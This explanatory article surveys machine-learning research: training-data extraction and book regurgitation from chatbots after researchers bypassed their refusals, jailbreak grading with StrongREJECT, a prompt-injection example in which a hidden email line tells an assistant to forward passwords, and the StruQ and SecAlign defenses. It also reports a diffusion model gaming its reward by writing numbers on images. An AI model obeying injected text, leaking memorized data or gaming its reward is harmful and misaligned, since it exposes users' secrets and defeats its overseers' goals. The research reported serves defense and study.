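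Most of the memorized text was harmless, such as news headlines, error logs and software licenses. But 32 passages included contact details, 16 of them for private individuals. In one case, GPT-2 produced a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. All of this was already public, which is partly why the researchers chose GPT-2. But the person had posted it as contact information for a software project, not for a chatbot to repeat.

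Larger versions of GPT-2 memorized more. In a test using web links that appeared many times in a single training document, the largest version reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none without extra hints.

Training a model to be a well-behaved assistant does not remove what it has memorized. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a way to make ChatGPT produce training data 150 times as often as in normal use. They also showed that an attacker could recover gigabytes of training text from models with openly available weights.

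In later work on whole books, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked four commercial models in August and September 2025 to continue the text of published novels (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word, though the researchers had not tried to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers bypassed these refusals, Claude reproduced 95.8% of the book, and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% before refusing again.

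These are extreme cases, since most of the team's experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them, and newer models have since replaced all four. The web also contains many copies and quotations of a famous novel, so these results are a poor guide to the risk that a model will reproduce a phone number.

Exact matching can also miss memorization. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with a few small changes. The study again found a higher extraction risk in larger models, this time in Meta's Llama 2 family.

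### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

A **jailbreak** is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it is supposed to refuse, as Claude and GPT-4.1 did with the novels. Many papers on jailbreaks report success rates near 100%. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), who all worked at CHAI, argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that these rates are often greatly exaggerated.

A test that looks only for refusals will count a jailbreak as successful even if the model agrees to help but then gives vague or wrong instructions that are useless to the person asking. StrongREJECT uses questions that call for specific harmful information, and its automated grader scores how useful each answer would be to that person. The grader's scores agreed with human judgments better than those of earlier graders, which significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked.

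Souly and colleagues also found an unexpected reason for the gap. Jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so its answers get worse. Some jailbreaks are therefore less dangerous than their reported success rates suggest, but not all are harmless, as Claude's nearly complete copy of the novel shows.

Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user tries to misuse the model, a **prompt injection** may make the user the victim. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize her email, and one message contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward her passwords. The assistant receives her request and the email as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden line as if she had written it.

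*StruQ* (2024) separates the user's instructions from the data. A program in front of the model puts them in different parts of the input, and the developers train the model to follow only the instructions in the first part. The resulting models resisted a wide range of prompt injections written by people, with little loss of usefulness. They were also harder to attack with injections refined by automated search, but these could still succeed.

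*SecAlign* (2024) addresses that remaining weakness with preference training. The model learns from pairs of answers in which the better one follows the user's instruction and the worse one follows the injected instruction. In the paper's tests, the automated attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time without a defense. SecAlign stopped the simpler attacks and cut the automated attacks' success rate to less than a quarter of the rate against StruQ.

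The SecAlign paper cited this as a hint that it might be possible to secure language models against prompt injection, even though image classifiers had proved so difficult to secure against adversarial examples. But *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested both defenses on a wider variety of tasks and injected instructions, and found that neither worked as well as first reported.

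## What did its posts report on training methods and on effects on people?

SecAlign changes a model's training to protect it from one kind of attack. Other BAIR Blog posts covered training methods with broader uses. What a system learns from these methods depends on what they optimize. Some posts also covered how automated decisions and chatbots affect people.

### Reward under a limit

The dishwasher robot ruined a painted bowl because its reward function left out paint. Its designers could subtract points for every ruined bowl, but they would have to guess how many. If the penalty is too small, the robot will still ruin bowls whenever that saves time, and if it is too large, the robot may stop loading dishes.

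Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, let designers set a limit on harm instead. The robot looks for the policy π that solves

maximize J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here, J(π) is the robot's expected total reward, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. The cost might be 1 for every moment the robot spends in an unsafe position.

After each batch of practice, the algorithm considers only policies close to the current one, because it can predict their rewards and costs fairly well from the data it has just collected. It picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. If a bad policy update has taken the robot so far over the limit that no nearby policy qualifies, the algorithm temporarily ignores reward and only reduces the cost.

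Earlier methods could guarantee a safe policy only at the end of training, which would not protect someone working next to a factory robot that is still learning. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far each update can exceed the safety limit. The practical version of their method relies on further approximations, so they added a safety margin based on the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

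They tested the method on simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside an area narrower than the circle. The method kept costs close to the limit throughout training. With another method, which adjusted its penalty gradually, costs spiked when the ant learned to run.

Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty of 1, the ant collected plenty of reward but incurred very high safety costs, and with a penalty of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

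The limit applies to the average cost, so it doesn't rule out an occasional disastrous run. Designers still have to think of the cost, so a robot whose designers forgot about paint would ruin the bowl under this method too.

### Rewarding an image model

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Ordinary training teaches it to produce images like those in its training data, but a user may care more about whether the image is attractive or matches the request.

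Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called DDPO for optimizing such goals directly. It treats each of the model's 50 denoising steps as an action, with a single reward at the end for the finished image. The simplest version changes the model in the direction

E[ r(x₀, c) × Σ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

where c is the request, xₜ is the image with t steps left to go, and x₀ is the finished image. If the finished image earns a high reward, every step that led to it becomes more likely. Splitting the process up makes the calculation possible, because the probability of a whole image is intractable while the probability of each small step has a simple formula.

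One reward was an automated estimate of how attractive people would find the image, learned from 176,000 human ratings. On 50 images of a wolf, training raised the average estimate from 5.95 to 6.63 on a ten-point scale. Another reward measured how closely the image matched the request. A second model, LLaVA, described the image, and the reward was higher the closer the description was to the request.

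The training examples for this reward covered 45 animals and three activities. The original model never successfully drew a dolphin riding a bike, so training on that request alone would have given it no reward to learn from. It improved on that request because what it learned from others carried over. It also improved on requests that weren't in its training examples, such as a duck taking an exam.

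However, the model could earn a high reward without doing what the researchers wanted. When they rewarded images that were hard to compress, it eventually produced pure noise. When they asked for a certain number of animals, it learned to write the number on the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The writing misled LLaVA about the count, much as the stickers in Eykholt's study misled a classifier about a stop sign.

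Researchers call this **over-optimization**, meaning that the reward keeps rising while the results get worse. Black and colleagues had no general way to prevent it, so they checked the images by hand and used the last version of the model before quality dropped. DDPO is still a standard baseline, for example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the researchers could train on only two denoising steps because memory was limited.

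### Learning from the difference between two answers

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** is the usual way to turn a language model into a helpful assistant. Developers first train the model on good example answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

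The reward model usually assumes that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is about 73%. If they are 102 and 101, it is still 73%. People's choices therefore reveal only the difference between two scores, and the scores themselves could be off by any constant.

The BAIR post "Rethinking the Role of PPO in RLHF" is based on research into PPO, the standard algorithm for the last stage of RLHF. PPO compares each answer's score with a learned estimate of the typical score for that request. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that adding a constant to the scores can change what PPO does, even though this doesn't change what people prefer. Their own algorithm, P3O, generates two answers to the same request and learns from the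 difference in their scores, which stays the same when a constant is added to both. P3O is also simpler because it doesn't estimate a typical score.

The team trained models with up to six billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and answer questions. On the question-answering task, GPT-4 rated P3O's answers above PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons, and above those the model gave before reinforcement learning in 69.3%.

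The comparison with DPO, another popular method, shows why the penalty for drifting from the starting model matters. The reward model scored DPO's answers higher 49.5% of the time, but GPT-4 rated them higher only 45.4% of the time. DPO had moved further from the starting model, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this may have hurt its answers.

The 57% figure is a modest advantage, and it depends on GPT-4's judgment, since no people rated these answers. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But people can also misjudge which answer is better, as another Berkeley team had found a few months earlier.

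### Koala and what the raters missed

In 2023, the BAIR Blog introduced Koala, a chatbot for academic research. Koala was one of several chatbots that developers built by imitation, which means training an openly available model on the answers of a stronger commercial one such as ChatGPT. This is far cheaper than building a strong model from scratch, and many developers reported that their chatbots were nearly as good as the commercial models they imitated.

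That May, the seven researchers who wrote the Koala post and one new colleague published a much less favorable assessment of the approach. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained a series of models on up to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of imitation data, most of it conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online.

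The first results were encouraging. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

The researchers then tested specific abilities, including factual knowledge and coding. Imitating ChatGPT's general conversations did not improve the models' scores on any of these tests and sometimes lowered them. The figures below are scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

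| Training | Smaller model (7 billion parameters) | Larger model (13 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's general conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% after the most imitation training. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One model explained a technical point about reinforcement learning in ChatGPT's layout of an introduction, a list of differences and a summary. The explanation was completely wrong, but a crowd worker without specialist knowledge could easily miss that.

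Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers could not close the gap with ChatGPT through imitation unless they collected an enormous amount of data, and would do better to build stronger original models. Imitation did work well for a narrow task, as the bottom row of the table shows. It also passed on some of ChatGPT's caution, so the models produced less toxic text.

The paper tested newly trained models and did not quote the Koala post, so it corrects the approach rather than any particular sentence on the blog. The correction came quickly, and from the same people who made Koala. It shows that even a blind comparison with human raters can make a chatbot look much better than it is. StrongREJECT later showed that jailbreak results had been inflated in a similar way.

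### How a fair lending rule can do harm

Suppose a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if she repays a loan and falls by 150 if she defaults. If she has a 60% chance of repaying, the expected change is

0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150 = −15

so the loan will probably help her but lowers her score on average. She needs a better than two-in-three chance of repaying before the expected change is positive.

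Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) used this kind of model in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* to study rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group. One such rule, demographic parity, requires a bank to lend to the same share of people in each group.

An invented example shows how the rule can backfire. Group A has 100 people, of whom 10 have a 90% chance of repaying and 90 have a 60% chance. Group B has 900 people, of whom 540 have a 90% chance and 360 have a 50% chance. The bank earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so it makes money only on people with more than an 80% chance of repaying.

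Without the rule, the bank lends to 10% of group A and 60% of group B. Borrowers' scores rise by 52.5 points on average, which raises group A's overall average by 5.25 points.

Under the rule, the bank has to make the two percentages equal. Turning away 450 good customers in group B would cost it 225 units, while lending to 50 more people in group A would cost only 50. It therefore makes the extra loans, each of which lowers the borrower's expected score by 15 points. Group A's average falls by 2.25 points instead of rising by 5.25.

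The harm in this example depends on group A being small. If it were as large as group B, the bank would lose more on the extra loans to group A than by turning away customers in group B, so it would cut its lending to group B instead. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, demographic parity lowers a group's average score if the group is a small enough share of the population. They also proved that a bank that simply maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score, as long as every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score.

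Another rule, equal opportunity, requires that, among people who would repay, the bank lend to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity and demographic parity can each cause the harm in cases where the other avoids it. Equal opportunity can even lead the bank to lend to fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would without any rule.

The paper also identifies conditions under which fairness rules help. They are more likely to help if the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, because it then lends that group too little without them. Simulations based on about 300,000 real credit scores from 2003 matched the theory.

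Liu and colleagues also suggested an alternative, which is to choose the lending policy that raises the disadvantaged group's scores the most while capping how much profit the bank gives up. This requires reasonably good predictions of how loans affect scores. The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged, so it can miss some of the harm of being turned down.

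### Explaining and documenting decisions

Sarah Dean, who co-wrote the lending paper, also worked on Reward Reports, a proposed form of documentation for systems that use reinforcement learning. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents the proposal to researchers, and *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) addresses public policy. CHAI supported earlier stages of the policy research. Such records could be useful in the lending example, because a bank that wrote down how it expected its rule to affect borrowers' scores could later check whether that had happened.

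*NBDT* (2020) introduced Neural-Backed Decision Trees, which replace the last step of an image classifier with a series of simpler choices. A tree might first separate animals from vehicles, then narrow down the type of animal. According to *TUTOR* (2020), these trees perform nearly as well as the original neural network, and their decisions are easier to explain.

The explanations are partly guesswork, though. The follow-up paper *SegNBDT* (2020) notes that the method does not tie a choice to anything visible in the image, so "animal or vehicle" is only a hypothesis about what the tree is separating. *SegNBDT* tried to identify the visual features behind each choice, such as wheels.

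### How ChatGPT responds to different kinds of English

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how the chatbot treats people who do not write in Standard American or Standard British English. They tested those two varieties and eight others: African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English.

The researchers first gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each variety of English, on everyday topics, and counted how many of that variety's distinctive features appeared in the replies. The replies kept 78% of the features of Standard American English, 72% of those of Standard British English, 16% for Indian English and 2% for Jamaican English. GPT-3.5 also tended to switch to American spelling, even when replying to British writers.

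Native speakers of each variety then rated replies on a five-point scale. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, they rated GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight as

- 25% more demeaning
- 19% more stereotyping
- 15% more condescending
- 9% worse at understanding the message.

However, replies to African American English were no more stereotyping than replies to the standard varieties, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found a lot of bias against its speakers. Raters also found replies to the eight varieties slightly more respectful overall.

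When asked to copy the writer's style, GPT-3.5 understood the messages less well and stereotyped more. One Singaporean rater called an exaggerated imitation of Singlish "slightly cringeworthy". When imitating the writer, GPT-4 was warmer and understood more, but it also stereotyped 18% more than GPT-3.5 did. The gap between the standard varieties and the others narrowed, but only because stereotyping increased more in replies to the standard ones.

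Some of the difference between varieties may be due to the type of message, because the standard American and British messages came from Reddit, while those in five of the other varieties were personal letters. Each variety also had its own raters, who may have used the scale differently, and most of the raters lived in Europe or North America. These problems matter less for the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the same groups rated both.

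Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) later found a similar problem in German. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, they gave models sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, and the same sentences in standard German. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with more negative traits, and the bias carried over into decisions the models made about people. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect produced more bias than showing it text in the dialect, whereas earlier work had found little bias when a prompt named a person's group openly.
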